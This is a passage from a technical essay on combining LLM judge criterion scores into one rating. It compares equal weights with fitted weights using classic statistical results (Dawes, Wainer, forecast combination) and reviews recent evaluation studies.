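where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\rho$ at 0.89, equal weights reverse 3% of pairs with a gap of one standard deviation and 42% of pairs with a gap of a tenth of that. Even with $\rho$ at 0.99 they reverse 26% of the closer pairs. A benchmark that sets strong models against weak ones contains mostly wide gaps and will make the weights look unimportant. A developer who samples 16 answers from one model and keeps the best is choosing among much narrower gaps.

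### The flat maximum

Dawes borrowed the phrase "flat maximum" from the decision researchers Detlof von Winterfeldt and Ward Edwards. It means that weights fairly near the optimal ones predict almost as accurately. Even swapping the weights of two uncorrelated predictors, from $X+2Y$ to $2X+Y$, gives a sum that has a correlation of 0.80 with the original.

Rozeboom's formula explains the flatness. The lost share of variation, $1-\rho^2$, grows roughly with the square of $v$, so weights half as unequal lose about a quarter as much. The share of reversed pairs, however, grows roughly in proportion to $v$, because the angle between the axes satisfies $\tan\theta = v\sqrt{1-\alpha}$. Two aggregators can therefore be highly correlated and still disagree about a noticeable number of pairs.

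The oldest version of the result is from Samuel Wilks, who proved in 1938 that with enough positively correlated predictors, almost any positive weights give the same prediction. In the formula above, $\alpha$ approaches 1 as criteria are added, so $\rho$ does too, provided that $v$ stays bounded. The proviso matters. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives the lower bound that Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth derived in 1975 for the case in which every pair of predictors has the same correlation $r$:

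$$\rho^2_{\min} = \frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

The correlation $\rho$ is lowest when one criterion has all the true weight. With ten criteria, this minimum is 0.32 if they are uncorrelated and 0.74 if they correlate at 0.5. Adding criteria lowers it. Wilks's theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that equal weights will work well for a rubric with one vital criterion and many minor ones.

Dawes proved a different point, that equal weights must beat random positive weights on average. Take $M$ standardized models, where model $j$ has a positive correlation $r_j$ with the target, and let $\bar r$ be the average correlation between models. The sum of the models correlates with the target at

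$$\frac{\sum_j r_j}{\sqrt{M+M(M-1)\bar r}} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_j r_j}{M}$$

The inequality holds because $\bar r$ can't exceed 1, so the denominator on the left can't exceed $M$. The combined model therefore predicts at least as well as its members do on average. Now let the members be random positive weightings. Over many draws every criterion gets the same average weight, so the combined model is the equal-weight model. (Standardizing each random model can tilt the average slightly if some criteria are more redundant than others. Without that step, the proof still works for an average that counts models with a larger spread more heavily.)

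The theorem is another reason to doubt the figures for Yu and Kuncel's largest sample, in which random weights did better on average than equal weights. But it applies only to the average. Some random weightings beat equal weights, and weights chosen by someone who knows which criteria matter can too.

### Wainer's theorem and its corrections

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, tried to set an upper limit on the predictive accuracy lost by using equal weights. The theorem covers $K$ uncorrelated, standardized predictors whose true regression weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. According to the theorem, replacing every weight with 0.5 reduces the share of variation explained in the target by less than $K/96$ on average.

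Wainer's proof correctly starts from the fact that using 0.5 in place of a true weight $\beta$ loses $(\beta-0.5)^2$ of the variation. Wainer then integrates this loss over the interval to get an average of 1/96, but doesn't divide by the interval's width, 0.5. The correct average is 1/48, twice as large.

Laughlin published a correction to the theorem in 1978, and a year later Rozeboom found a more serious problem. When predictors are uncorrelated, each squared weight is that predictor's share of the explained variation, and the shares can't add up to more than 1. If the weights average 0.5, their squares average at least 0.25, and more if the weights vary. At most three predictors can therefore meet the theorem's conditions, so it can't apply to a rubric with ten criteria.

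Rozeboom accepted a more modest version of Wainer's conclusion. If the criteria are fairly numerous and reasonably correlated, rounding good weights to a few whole numbers hardly changes the result, and "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort." The ten-criterion example supports this even though its criteria are uncorrelated. Weighting the three least important criteria 1, the middle four 2 and the top three 3 raises the total's correlation with the true total to 0.98 and cuts the share of reversed pairs from 15% to under 6%.

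Coarse weights can be good enough in practice too. McClelland describes a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes, using weights from the Automobile Club of Southern California. Equal weights picked a car worth 59 points on the club's scale, when the best was worth 68. Weights based only on the order of importance picked the best car. So a developer who correctly sorts criteria into three levels of importance may get most of the benefit of exact weights without any labels.

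### Noise in fitted weights

The discussion so far has assumed that the true weights are known, but a developer who fits weights has only noisy estimates of them. Outliers can change these estimates a lot, whereas equal weights, as Wainer pointed out, don't depend on the sample.

The two kinds of error can be put on the same scale. With $N$ labels, estimating the relative importance of $K$ criteria by least squares adds roughly $(K-1)/N$ of the unexplained variation to the prediction error. Equal weights add $R^2(1-\rho^2)$, however many labels there are. The two are equal when

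$$N \approx (K-1)\,\frac{1-R^2}{R^2(1-\rho^2)}$$

For the weights 1 to 10, fitting starts to pay at about these numbers of labels:

| | Criteria uncorrelated | Every pair correlates 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best sum correlates 0.5 with the ratings | 130 | 1,100 |
| Best sum correlates 0.7 with the ratings | 40 | 400 |

Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 observations per predictor would require 150 to 200 observations for ten predictors. The rule came from simulations by Schmidt, Goldberg and Claudy, alongside algebraic work by Einhorn and Hogarth and by Srinivasan. Dawes noted that the exact number depends on how predictable the target is and how the predictors correlate. In the table, strongly correlated criteria raise the requirement about ninefold, because getting the weights right improves predictions so little.

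Sprejer and colleagues had 1,600 training examples for ten judges, which is more than the break-even number in all four cells. Noise in the fitted weights should add error equal to only about 0.6% (9/1,600) of the unexplained variation. If fitted linear weights fail to beat equal weights with that much data, sampling noise is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, the best weights are close to equal, or the judges' scores are so correlated that the weights hardly matter. Pairwise choices carry less information than ratings, so a developer with 1,600 choices would be somewhat closer to the break-even number.

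The neural aggregators in that study had only about one to four training examples per parameter. The rule for regression weights doesn't transfer directly to networks, since training methods can limit the effect of unused parameters, but noise is a much more plausible explanation for a network's disappointing performance than for a linear model's.

Einhorn and Hogarth did not support equal weights when the sample was large enough to show that the true weights differ. Wainer replied that the loss from equal weights would be small even if the true weights were known exactly. Because the theorem is now limited to three predictors, that reply is no longer a general answer, and the loss has to be calculated for the specific weights and correlations.

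Developers can also partly constrain the weights instead of setting them equal or fitting them freely. *A Constrained Linear Estimator for Multiple Regression* (Davis-Stober, Dana and Budescu, 2010) treats equal weighting and take-the-best, which decides on a single cue, as constrained forms of regression. If a developer fixes the ratios between ten weights in advance, they only have to estimate a common multiplier. The predictions are biased whenever the chosen ratios are wrong, but they vary much less from sample to sample. A softer constraint pulls the fitted weights toward equality and loosens as labels accumulate, which suits a developer with a few hundred labels better than equal or freely fitted weights.

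### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists encountered the same problem in forecasting. In 1969, Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for combining several forecasts of one quantity, such as next quarter's growth. In practice, a plain average repeatedly did as well or better. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts that James Stock and Mark Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

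The most common explanation is estimation error. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) summarizes a 2009 analysis by Smith and Wallis in which, if the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds more error than using them can remove. All the forecasts may also be so weak that none deserves extra weight. Or the best weights may change over time, so that a regression finds only their past average. Similarly, rubric weights fitted to one group of raters or one mix of prompts may be wrong for the next, and collecting more labels from the original source wouldn't reveal the problem.

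Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, examine how much estimated weights can improve on a simple average. They used forecasts of real GDP from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2019 and formed all 6,648 groups of three forecasters who shared more than 40 periods. The average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups on periods not used for fitting. The forecasters' errors had similar variances and were all positively correlated, which keeps the possible gain from estimating weights small. Estimating two free weights from 40 periods increases forecast error by about 2/40, or 5%, which is enough to cancel a small gain.

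Under those conditions, Elliott and Liao prove that averaging does worst when the ideal rule is to discard some forecasts and average the rest. They advise choosing which forecasts to keep and then weighting them equally. For a rubric, this would mean dropping weak criteria before worrying about exact weights. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Lee and Lee, 2025) also starts from the average, but adds other patterns that the forecasts share when doing so improves on the average.

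The puzzle is limited evidence about rubrics. Forecasters all estimate the same number, so averaging cancels their separate errors. But rubric criteria measure different qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and people may care more about one than another. The forecasters are more like a panel of LLM judges who each give an overall verdict on the same response.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), an earlier paper with the same title as Lee and Lee's, finds that tests comparing two combinations of the same forecasts have little power, and that the weights must differ surprisingly widely before the tests detect a difference. Pairwise accuracy has a similar problem. In the ten-criterion example with correlations of 0.5, the best weights lead equal weights by 0.4 points, and it would take about 14,000 labelled pairs for that lead to reach two standard errors. With uncorrelated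 criteria, the lead is 3.4 points and about 500 pairs are enough. If both rules score about the same on a benchmark of a few hundred pairs, that doesn't show that the weights are equally good.

### Dominant, irrelevant and reversed criteria

Everything above assumes that a higher score on every criterion is better and that no criterion matters vastly more than the rest. Suppose one of ten uncorrelated criteria has a true weight of 10 and the other nine have a weight of 1. The correlation between the true total and the equal-weight total is 0.58, and equal weights rank 30% of pairs in the wrong order. If every pair of criteria has a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the totals rises to 0.92 and the share of misranked pairs falls to 13%. On a factual question where correctness matters far more than style, positive correlations between criteria therefore reduce the error from equal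 weights but don't eliminate it.

Irrelevant criteria do damage of their own. Ten useful, equally important criteria mixed with ten irrelevant ones give a correlation of 0.71, if all twenty are uncorrelated, and reverse a quarter of pairs. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the correlation formula also shows how weak a new one can be before including it at equal weight makes the ranking worse. Let $K$ existing criteria have a true weight of 1 and a new one have a true weight of $w$. Adding the new criterion at equal weight raises the correlation only if

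$$w > \sqrt{K(K+1)} - K$$

The threshold is 0.49 for nine existing criteria and approaches 0.5 as $K$ grows. A new criterion therefore needs to matter about half as much as the others to be worth adding, which is a demanding standard for the last few items on a long checklist.

A wrong sign is worse than a zero. If ten uncorrelated criteria are equally important and one has the wrong sign, nine terms add and one subtracts:

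$$\rho = \frac{9-1}{10} = 0.80$$

With three criteria, the result is $(2-1)/3$, or 0.33, and the share of reversed pairs rises from 20% to 39%. The effect also depends on which criterion has the wrong sign. If the true weights are 1 to 10 and the aggregator weights all criteria equally, reversing the least important criterion lowers the correlation from 0.89 to 0.85, while reversing the most important lowers it to 0.56.

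Wainer recommended orienting every predictor so that higher values predict a higher outcome, discarding those with an unclear direction, and checking that all the correlations between predictors are positive. The check needs no labels, and when the other criteria agree, a reversed one correlates negatively with them. The check doesn't help when the criteria are uncorrelated, which is also when a wrong sign does the most harm.

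### Criteria that trade off against each other

McClelland's main objection to equal weights concerns negative correlations. If thorough responses tend to be long and concise ones tend to leave things out, the sum of the thoroughness and concision scores barely varies from response to response. Responses differ mainly in the balance between the two, which an equally weighted sum doesn't measure. When two attributes correlate at −0.93 and their true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, equal weights capture only about 12% of the variation in true value. At that correlation, using only the more important attribute works better than equal weighting whenever its true weight exceeds 0.58.

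With more criteria, much weaker negative correlations are enough to make the weights matter. As the table of reversed pairs shows, ten criteria that each correlate −0.1 with the others lower $\rho$ to 0.50, and one pair in three changes order. The correlations can't all be much more negative than that, because the lowest possible value for $K$ equally correlated criteria is $-1/(K-1)$, or −0.11 for ten.

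McClelland argued that negative correlations between measures of quality are normal when a decision is hard. Nobody needs weights to reject a response that is worse than another on every criterion. Each remaining response beats any other on at least one criterion and loses on at least one. In simulated sets of such options, the average correlation between criteria was close to the lowest possible value. Scores that correlate positively across all responses can therefore correlate negatively among the remaining ones.

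Among the Denver bullets, for example, Dawes had counted eight that were not plainly inferior to another. McClelland reanalysed the data for 80 bullets using stopping power and severity of injury, and found that only three could have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights. Bad weights would therefore still lead to one of these three, but the three were very different, so it mattered which one was chosen. For someone who put 70% of the weight on stopping power, the bullet chosen with equal weights would give only 65% of the achievable value.

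The correlation can also overstate the harm from using equal weights. In another of McClelland's examples, the options lie along a quarter circle, so a gain on one attribute means a loss on the other, and the true weights are again 0.75 and 0.25. The best option scores 0.95 and 0.32, while equal weights choose one that scores 0.71 on both. That choice still delivers 90% of the best possible value, even though the correlation across the whole set is very low. Wrong weights therefore do less harm when picking one good response from a batch than when ranking all of them. A preference benchmark with many lopsided pairs will also contain plenty that every positive weighting gets right.

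The average correlation between criteria can hide a trade-off between groups of them. Suppose five criteria concern content and five concern style, with correlations of 0.7 within each group and none between them. The average correlation is 0.31. For readers who weight content three times as heavily as style, Rozeboom's approximation predicts that equally weighted scores will have a correlation of 0.98 with the readers' own weighted scores and reverse 7% of pairs. The full formula gives 0.89 and 15%, the same as for ten uncorrelated criteria with weights of 1 to 10. Rozeboom warned about this case, where the scores have a strong second dimension and the true weights happen to favour one end of it. A developer should therefore look at the whole table of correlations.

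### When a higher score is not always better

Weighted sums also require that a higher score on each criterion predict a better outcome, whatever the scores on the others. Dawes called this conditional monotonicity. The relationship doesn't have to be linear, and criteria may strengthen or weaken one another's effects, as long as no effect changes direction.

An equally weighted sum can track the product of two criteria closely or not at all, depending on whether a higher score can lower the product. Suppose two criteria are independent, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the true value of a response is their product. Each criterion matters more when the other is high, but raising a score never lowers the value, and the sum has a 0.93 correlation with the true value. If the scores instead run from −0.5 to 0.5, a higher score on one criterion raises the product when the other is positive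 and lowers it when the other is negative. The correlation is then zero, and no other pair of weights improves it.

The effect of a judge criterion can keep the same sign or change sign. Detail probably adds more to a correct answer than to a partly correct one, and a sum can approximate that difference. But detail may make a false answer more misleading, in which case its effect becomes negative. The effect of length can change sign regardless of the other criteria, if readers dislike answers that are too short or too long. An additive model can fit a preference for medium length, but not an effect of detail that depends on correctness.

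The prompt can also change the sign of a criterion's weight. Willingness to comply should raise a response's score when someone asks for a recipe and lower it when someone asks for help with a poisoning. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common and the effects are equally strong, the best single weight for compliance is zero, even when fitted on a million labels. A nonzero weight would remove errors on one kind of prompt but add as many on the other.

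## Experiments that combine graded judge scores

Only experiments can measure how much accuracy equal weights lose on real judge scores. An ideal experiment would combine the same criterion scores with equal weights and with fitted weights, then compare both totals with people's overall ratings of new responses. The comparison by Sprejer and colleagues comes close, but it uses simulated raters. Several studies with human ratings did not test equal weights.

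### Ten judges and fourteen simulated raters

Sprejer and colleagues took 2,000 prompt-response pairs from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by language models. Their ten LLM judges scored each response from 0 to 4, and one of their 14 simulated personas, picked at random, gave it an overall rating from 0 to 10. The aggregators learned to predict that rating on 1,600 of the pairs and were tested on the other 400.

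| Aggregator | What it fits | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Best single judge, stretched to 0–10 | Nothing | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of ten judges, stretched to 0–10 | Nothing | 0.498 |
| Plain mean with linear regression | A slope and an intercept | 0.544 |
| Additive model | A curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Neural aggregator | Curves and interactions | **0.578** |

The mean of ten judges' scores easily beats the best single judge, whereas in the bankruptcy data one good ratio was enough. Sprejer and colleagues report that learned aggregators beat the plain mean by about 15%.

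### How much of the gain is rescaling

Part of that lead has nothing to do with weights. Multiplying a mean between 0 and 4 by 2.5 puts it on a scale from 0 to 10, but the personas may still be harsher than the judges or spread their ratings more widely. R² penalizes both mismatches:

$$R^2 = r^2 - \left(r - \frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_y}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\mu_p - \mu_y}{\sigma_y}\right)^2$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between predictions and ratings, $\mu_p$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predictions, and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are those of the ratings. The middle term penalizes predictions with the wrong spread, and the last term penalizes predictions that are too high or too low on average. Fitting a slope and an intercept removes almost all of both penalties and leaves $r$ unchanged.

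Sprejer and colleagues applied linear regression to the plain mean and to the best single judge, but reported only one R², 0.544, for these "learned linear baselines". That figure is most plausibly for the mean, since the best single judge scored much lower before the regression. Regression on the mean fits only a slope and an intercept, so all ten judges still count equally. If so, rescaling alone raises the plain mean's R² from 0.498 to 0.544, which accounts for 58% of the network's lead over the plain mean and 60% of the additive model's.

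Once the scale is corrected, the remaining difference is small. R² is then close to the squared correlation, so the equally weighted scores have a correlation of about 0.74 with the ratings, and the network's output about 0.76. If scores and ratings are normally distributed, those correlations correspond to pairwise accuracies of 76.4% and 77.5%. Sprejer and colleagues reported no ranking measure and list this as a limitation.

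With 400 test responses, a difference of 0.02 between the correlations is probably real, since it is two to three standard errors if the two sets of predictions are as similar as these results imply. But an automated search chose the settings for the network and the additive model, and the paper describes only a training set and a test set. If the search used the test responses, the true gap is even smaller.

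Equal weights scored far worse in an earlier version of the experiment, which Faustino, one of the team, described in July 2025 after a 48-hour hackathon. With 10,000 responses and eight personas, the plain mean reached an R² of 0.24, compared with 0.56 for an additive model and 0.57 for a network. Some of the judges were different too, so the two versions don't match exactly, but the learned aggregators scored about the same in both, while the plain mean's R² doubled in the later one. Faustino's post doesn't explain how the mean was converted to the raters' scale, and a poor conversion could produce most of the gap without changing the order of any pair of responses.

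### The missing regression with ten weights

The main comparison leaves out an obvious aggregator between the rescaled mean and the additive model, a linear regression with a separate weight for each judge. Without it, we can't tell whether the additive model's extra 0.031 came from weighting the judges unequally or from fitting a curve to each judge's scores. The curves could help even if the best weights are nearly equal, for instance if the personas care a lot about the difference between a false answer and a passable one but little about the last half-point of truthfulness.

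A ten-weight regression with an R² near 0.575 would point to unequal weights, and one near 0.544 would point to curves. With 1,600 examples, sampling noise would not have obscured the difference. Sprejer and colleagues' chart of later tests with distorted judges does include a line labelled "Linear Regression", but they don't specify its inputs.

Interactions between criteria seem to add very little, since the network's R² is only 0.003 higher than the additive model's. The difference was still only 0.01 in the hackathon version, which used five times as many responses.

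If the additive model is close to the best possible use of the ten scores, the equal-weight total must correlate about 0.97 with its predictions (0.738 divided by 0.758). The two aggregators would then disagree about the winner in 7% or 8% of random pairs, mostly ones with close scores. Such close agreement would mean that either the personas' weights were fairly even or the judges' scores were so strongly correlated that uneven weights made little difference.

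Sprejer and colleagues ranked the judges by importance, with truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency highest, and honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth lowest. They calculated a judge's importance as one minus the p-value of its curve. This score reflects confidence that the curve isn't flat, and with 1,600 examples a weak effect and a strong one can both score close to 1. The ranking therefore doesn't show that truthfulness should get, say, three times the weight of creativity.

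The low rank of harmlessness suggests a weakness in fitted aggregators. In Faustino's version, the curves for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or wavy, while those for relevance, reasoning and style rose steadily. One possible reason is that few of the responses were harmful, so these scores were of little use for predicting preferences. An aggregator fitted to such data learns to ignore harmlessness, even though it matters a great deal in the rare cases where a response is harmful. Equal weights would keep harmlessness at a tenth of the total, but that may also be too little to give a dangerous answer a low overall score.

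### Changing the simulated raters

The choice of raters affected R² much more than the choice of aggregator. With a separate aggregator for each persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. This gap of 0.25 is about three times the network's lead over the plain mean. Sprejer and colleagues suspect that the gap is due more to how consistently each persona rated than to what it valued.

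These results are for learned aggregators only, so there is no figure for how well the plain mean predicted the child persona's ratings. That would have been an especially interesting test of equal weights, because a child presumably cares less than a professor about logical consistency.

The additive model's increase from 0.575 for randomly drawn personas to 0.695 for the average of all 14 gives a rough idea of how much the personas agreed. If the model explains the same part of the ratings in both cases, the variance of the average rating is about 83% of the variance of a single persona's ratings (0.575/0.695). With 14 personas, that implies a correlation of about 0.8 between two personas' ratings of the same response. On this estimate, even personas as different as a child and a chief executive rate responses similarly, which is unsurprising when the same kind of model plays both.

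Language models standing in for people produced all the labels in this study, so the experiment shows that equal weights come close to learned aggregators at predicting simulated human preferences. If language models weigh qualities more evenly than people do, or treat them as more closely connected, the result will overstate how well equal weights compare with learned aggregators at predicting real human preferences.

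### Human ratings of conversations

A year earlier, Hashemi and colleagues had fitted an aggregator to ratings from real people, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. They trained their network on 741 ratings that 24 professional annotators gave to 250 synthetic conversations about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For the final test, 13 of the annotators talked to the help systems and rated their own satisfaction, producing 223 rated conversations.

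| Aggregator | Correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score alone | 0.143 |
| Judge's overall score, adjusted for each annotator | 0.211 |
| All nine scores, same network for every annotator | 0.198 |
| All nine scores, network adjusted for each annotator | **0.350** |

Hashemi and colleagues didn't test a plain average of the nine scores, so the gap between equal weights and the network is unknown. The fair comparison for an average would be the version of the network that scored 0.198, which is not a high score to match, since both treat all annotators alike. Most of the network's success depended on information about whose rating it was predicting, and no single set of weights, equal or fitted, can use that information.

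The correlation of 0.350 may be unreliable because it conflicts with the reported R². Hashemi and colleagues calculate from the size of the errors that the network explains about three quarters of the variation in satisfaction. But R² can't exceed the squared correlation, and a correlation of 0.350 allows at most 12%. Their results on synthetic conversations, where the correlation is 0.401, have the same problem. The R² values and the correlations can't both be right if they describe the same predictions and ratings, so the error figures or the correlations need some other explanation.

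The network also seems unstable. Removing the question about whether the system cited its sources cut the correlation from 0.350 to 0.075. The network still had eight scores, including the judge's overall score, but predicted worse than the version that used the overall score alone. Extra inputs shouldn't hurt an aggregator that has learned to weight them properly. Some of this may be overfitting, given 741 ratings and thousands of possible combinations of training settings.

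A further experiment compares how much bad aggregation and bad scores each hurt predictions. Hashemi and colleagues gave the network the annotator's own answers to the eight detailed questions, alongside the judge's scores. The correlation rose to 0.717, or 0.582 without adjusting for each annotator. So when the criterion scores are accurate, even a network that treats all annotators alike predicts satisfaction fairly well. GPT-3.5's scores were inaccurate, correlating 0.347 with the annotators' answers on whether sources were present, but only 0.030 on redundancy and 0.057 on conciseness. Equal weights would give the nearly random redundancy score as much influence as the one useful score. The network could learn to ignore redundancy, and removing that score left the network's correlation almost unchanged, at 0.348.

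### Equal weights against human ratings

*HD-Eval* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested a plain average on the same scores that its fitted aggregators used. In its method, a language model splits a few broad qualities, such as coherence, into narrower criteria. GPT-4 scores each text on all of them, and an aggregator learns to predict human ratings from the scores. The texts were news summaries (from the SummEval dataset), chatbot replies (Topical-Chat) and sentences generated from hotel data (SFHOT).

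Liu and colleagues made half of each dataset available for training and used the other half for testing. They give the training sizes as percentages, not as numbers of ratings. The table shows linear correlations with the human ratings, with rank correlations in brackets. Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so rescaling the scores without changing their order does not affect it.

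| Aggregator | Summaries | Chatbot replies | Hotel sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.555 (0.530) | 0.600 (0.615) | 0.406 (0.313) |
| Linear regression | 0.583 (0.534) | 0.599 (0.617) | **0.512** (**0.443**) |
| Neural aggregator | **0.617** (**0.535**) | **0.616** (**0.638**) | 0.510 (0.432) |

On the summaries, the network beats the plain average by 0.062 in linear correlation but by only 0.005 in rank correlation. Most of its advantage probably comes from matching the spacing of the human ratings, for instance by giving a few bad summaries much lower scores than the rest. This helps predict a rating but does little to help choose between two summaries. On chatbot replies, equal weights and linear regression tie on both measures, and the network is slightly better.

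On the hotel sentences, both fitted aggregators clearly outperform the equally weighted average, by about 0.1 in linear correlation and slightly more in rank correlation. The linear correlations correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 63% for the average and 67% for the regression. Linear regression does as well as the network, so the improvement must come from unequal weights rather than from curves or interactions. Sprejer and colleagues did not make this comparison. The gap could arise if some criteria in the rubric are irrelevant or negatively related to human preferences, but Liu and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

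The plain average had some disadvantages that a better equal-weight rule could avoid. For summaries and chatbot replies, the aggregators had to predict several human ratings, such as coherence and fluency. Liu and colleagues describe their baseline only as "a numeric average on all labels". If they used the same average to predict every rating, the fitted aggregators had an extra advantage, because they could use different weights for each. This can't explain the whole gap on hotel sentences, where naturalness was the only quality to predict. The average also gives a broad quality more influence if the language model split it into more parts.

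The average also had an advantage, because human ratings had already helped determine which criteria to split further. A developer without such ratings could not choose the criteria this way.

On chatbot replies, training linear regression on a quarter of the data instead of half reduced its linear correlation from 0.599 to 0.495, well below the plain average's 0.600. The rubric for these replies had 31 criteria, several of them near duplicates. "Topic relevance" appears twice, and factual accuracy appears alongside factual correctness. A regression has difficulty dividing weight among near duplicates, especially with few ratings per weight. Regression trained on a quarter of the data still had a higher linear correlation than the plain average on summaries (0.568) and hotel sentences (0.448).

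The network did better with a quarter of the data, scoring 0.591 on chatbot replies, even though it has more parameters than the regression. This is probably because training a network starts from small weights and changes them gradually, which limits overfitting. A linear regression with a penalty on large or uneven weights might have limited overfitting too, but Liu and colleagues didn't include one.

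These ratings came from people, but they measure particular qualities rather than overall preference. Three experts rated the summaries, and the correlation between two experts averaged 0.91 for consistency but only 0.65 for coherence and 0.54 for relevance. The simulated personas agreed more closely on a whole response than the experts did on coherence or relevance. Crowd workers had rated the same summaries, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the experts' (between −0.01 and 0.07). An aggregator fitted to the crowd workers' ratings would have learned little about what the experts valued.

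### Rescaling with human ratings

Human ratings also confirm how misleading an improvement in prediction error can be. Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative LLM Judges*, start from a judge that writes an explanation and gives one overall score, $b$. They convert the explanation into a list of numbers, $\phi(e)$, and predict the human rating with a regression:

$$f = \theta^\top \phi(e) + \beta b + c$$

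The method doesn't use criterion scores, so it couldn't be compared with an equally weighted baseline. But the regression can change both the scale of the judge's scores and the order of the responses, and the results show which improved.

On human ratings of summaries, with Prometheus (a language model trained for evaluation) as the judge and 859 ratings for training, the mean squared error fell from 6.35 for the original judge to 2.63 after correction. The correlation rose from 0.317 to 0.323, and the rank correlation fell from 0.315 to 0.292. The predictions became far more accurate but no better at ranking, because the original judge's scores were on the wrong scale. From these figures, guessing the average human rating for every summary would give an error of at most about 2.9, less than half the original judge's. Sahoo and colleagues found that 86 ratings were enough for the correction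 to beat the original judge's error.

Ranking improved on HelpSteer2, their other dataset with human ratings, in which people rated responses for helpfulness. Training on 2,030 ratings raised the correlation from 0.197 to 0.295 and the rank correlation from 0.152 to 0.244. Here the explanations contained information about helpfulness that the judge's score did not reflect. The remaining two datasets don't add evidence about human preferences, since GPT-4 ranked the responses in one and the other consists of synthetic pairs with deliberate flaws.

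HelpSteer2 would also suit a comparison of equal and fitted weights, which is missing from most of these studies. Its training set has about 20,300 responses that people rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An LLM judge could score the last four qualities, and researchers could then test whether equal or fitted weights on those scores better predict the human helpfulness ratings. Verbosity would be a good test of whether a criterion's name shows if higher scores should count for or against a response.

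Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, offer a cleaner example of rescaling. Their model treats the human view of a response, $Z^h$, as a corrected version of the judge's, $Z^l$:

$$Z^h = \frac{Z^l - \gamma^\top X}{\beta}$$

The list $X$ holds features such as length or sentiment that may affect the judge and people differently. Without those features, the correction only divides every score by the same number and adjusts the cutoffs between ratings. As long as $\beta$ is positive, it can't change which response has the higher underlying score. Maia Polo and colleagues found that even this version predicted human judgments better than the raw judge. They too correct one overall score rather than combine criteria, so their study has no equal-weight baseline.

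### Weights from helpful votes and other human signals

In *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) use separate criteria and thousands of training examples for each task. They did not test simple averaging, which they criticize for assuming that all criteria are equally important.

Their method, UniScore, finds weights without regression by comparing the texts with the highest and lowest labels, such as the reviews with the most and fewest helpful votes. For each criterion $k$, it measures how differently the two groups score as $d_k$, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. If criterion $i$ separates the groups better than criterion $j$, UniScore treats $i$ as $1 + 8(d_i - d_j)$ times as important as $j$, then finds weights that fit all these comparisons. A criterion gets a negative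 weight if the low-label group scores higher on it.

These weights are fitted to labels. But UniScore computes them one criterion at a time, so two criteria that measure the same thing both get full weight, whereas a regression would divide the weight between them.

Bang and colleagues used a small judge, Qwen3-1.7B, on three tasks. The labels were helpful votes on Amazon software reviews (10,224 training examples), the share of a reference summary's facts that a new summary kept (3,200), and tags marking tweets as depressive or not (22,090). People produced these labels, but none is a preference between two responses. Helpful votes also depend on how many people saw a review.

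| Aggregator | Votes, rank correlation | Votes, linear correlation | Facts kept, rank correlation | Depression tags, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.103 | 0.017 | 0.121 | 76.5% |
| Linear regression | 0.376 | **0.215** | 0.160 | 78.4% |
| Neural aggregator | 0.408 | 0.212 | **0.178** | **78.7%** |
| UniScore, best setting | **0.430** | 0.194 | 0.177 | 76.8% |

Bang and colleagues conclude that UniScore outperforms every baseline on every dataset and measure, but their figures don't support this. Regression has a higher linear correlation with votes than UniScore, and both regression and the network classify more tweets correctly. Linear and rank correlation probably favor different methods on votes because a few reviews collect a great many of them. Regression is fitted mainly to avoid large errors on those few reviews, while rank correlation takes every review's position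 into account.

The random weights can't replace the missing baseline because Bang and colleagues drew them between −1 and 1, which gives about half the criteria the wrong sign. Dawes's random weights predicted so well because he gave them the correct signs. Even with the wrong signs, Bang and colleagues' random weights classified the tweets almost as accurately as UniScore did.

For reviews, equal weights would probably have done badly unless someone first used labels to check the sign of each weight. UniScore's weights were 0.18 for specificity, 0.17 for expertise, −0.11 for clear sentiment, −0.07 for consistency and 0.47 for word count. Few people writing a rubric would guess that clear sentiment and consistency should count against a review. If the five scores were uncorrelated and had the same spread, an equal-weight total with all positive signs would correlate only 0.52 with UniScore's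 total, compared with 0.82 if it used UniScore's signs.

Word count, which is not a judge score, has by far the largest weight. Its share in the regression is 0.79, while expertise and specificity have slightly negative weights. Bang and colleagues call these weights counterintuitive, but they make sense if longer reviews get more votes and also tend to look more expert and specific. The small judge's scores may add little once the regression accounts for review length. Ranking the reviews by word count alone would have tested this.

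## Experiments that weight or count yes-or-no criteria

The fitted weights in the last section required every text in a dataset to be scored on the same criteria. For many language model rubrics, experts or language models instead write new criteria for each prompt, because a wedding speech and a question about drug interactions need different ones. Each criterion is usually a statement that a response either meets or fails.

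### Criteria that appear only once

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses two datasets that show the difference. RiceChem contains 1,240 student answers to four chemistry exam questions, with six to eight yes-or-no criteria per question. About 300 students answered each question, so each criterion recurs about 300 times, often enough to recover the graders' weights by least-squares regression on the total marks. For three of the four questions, the recovered weights clustered near whole numbers and explained at least 98.5% of the variation in marks.

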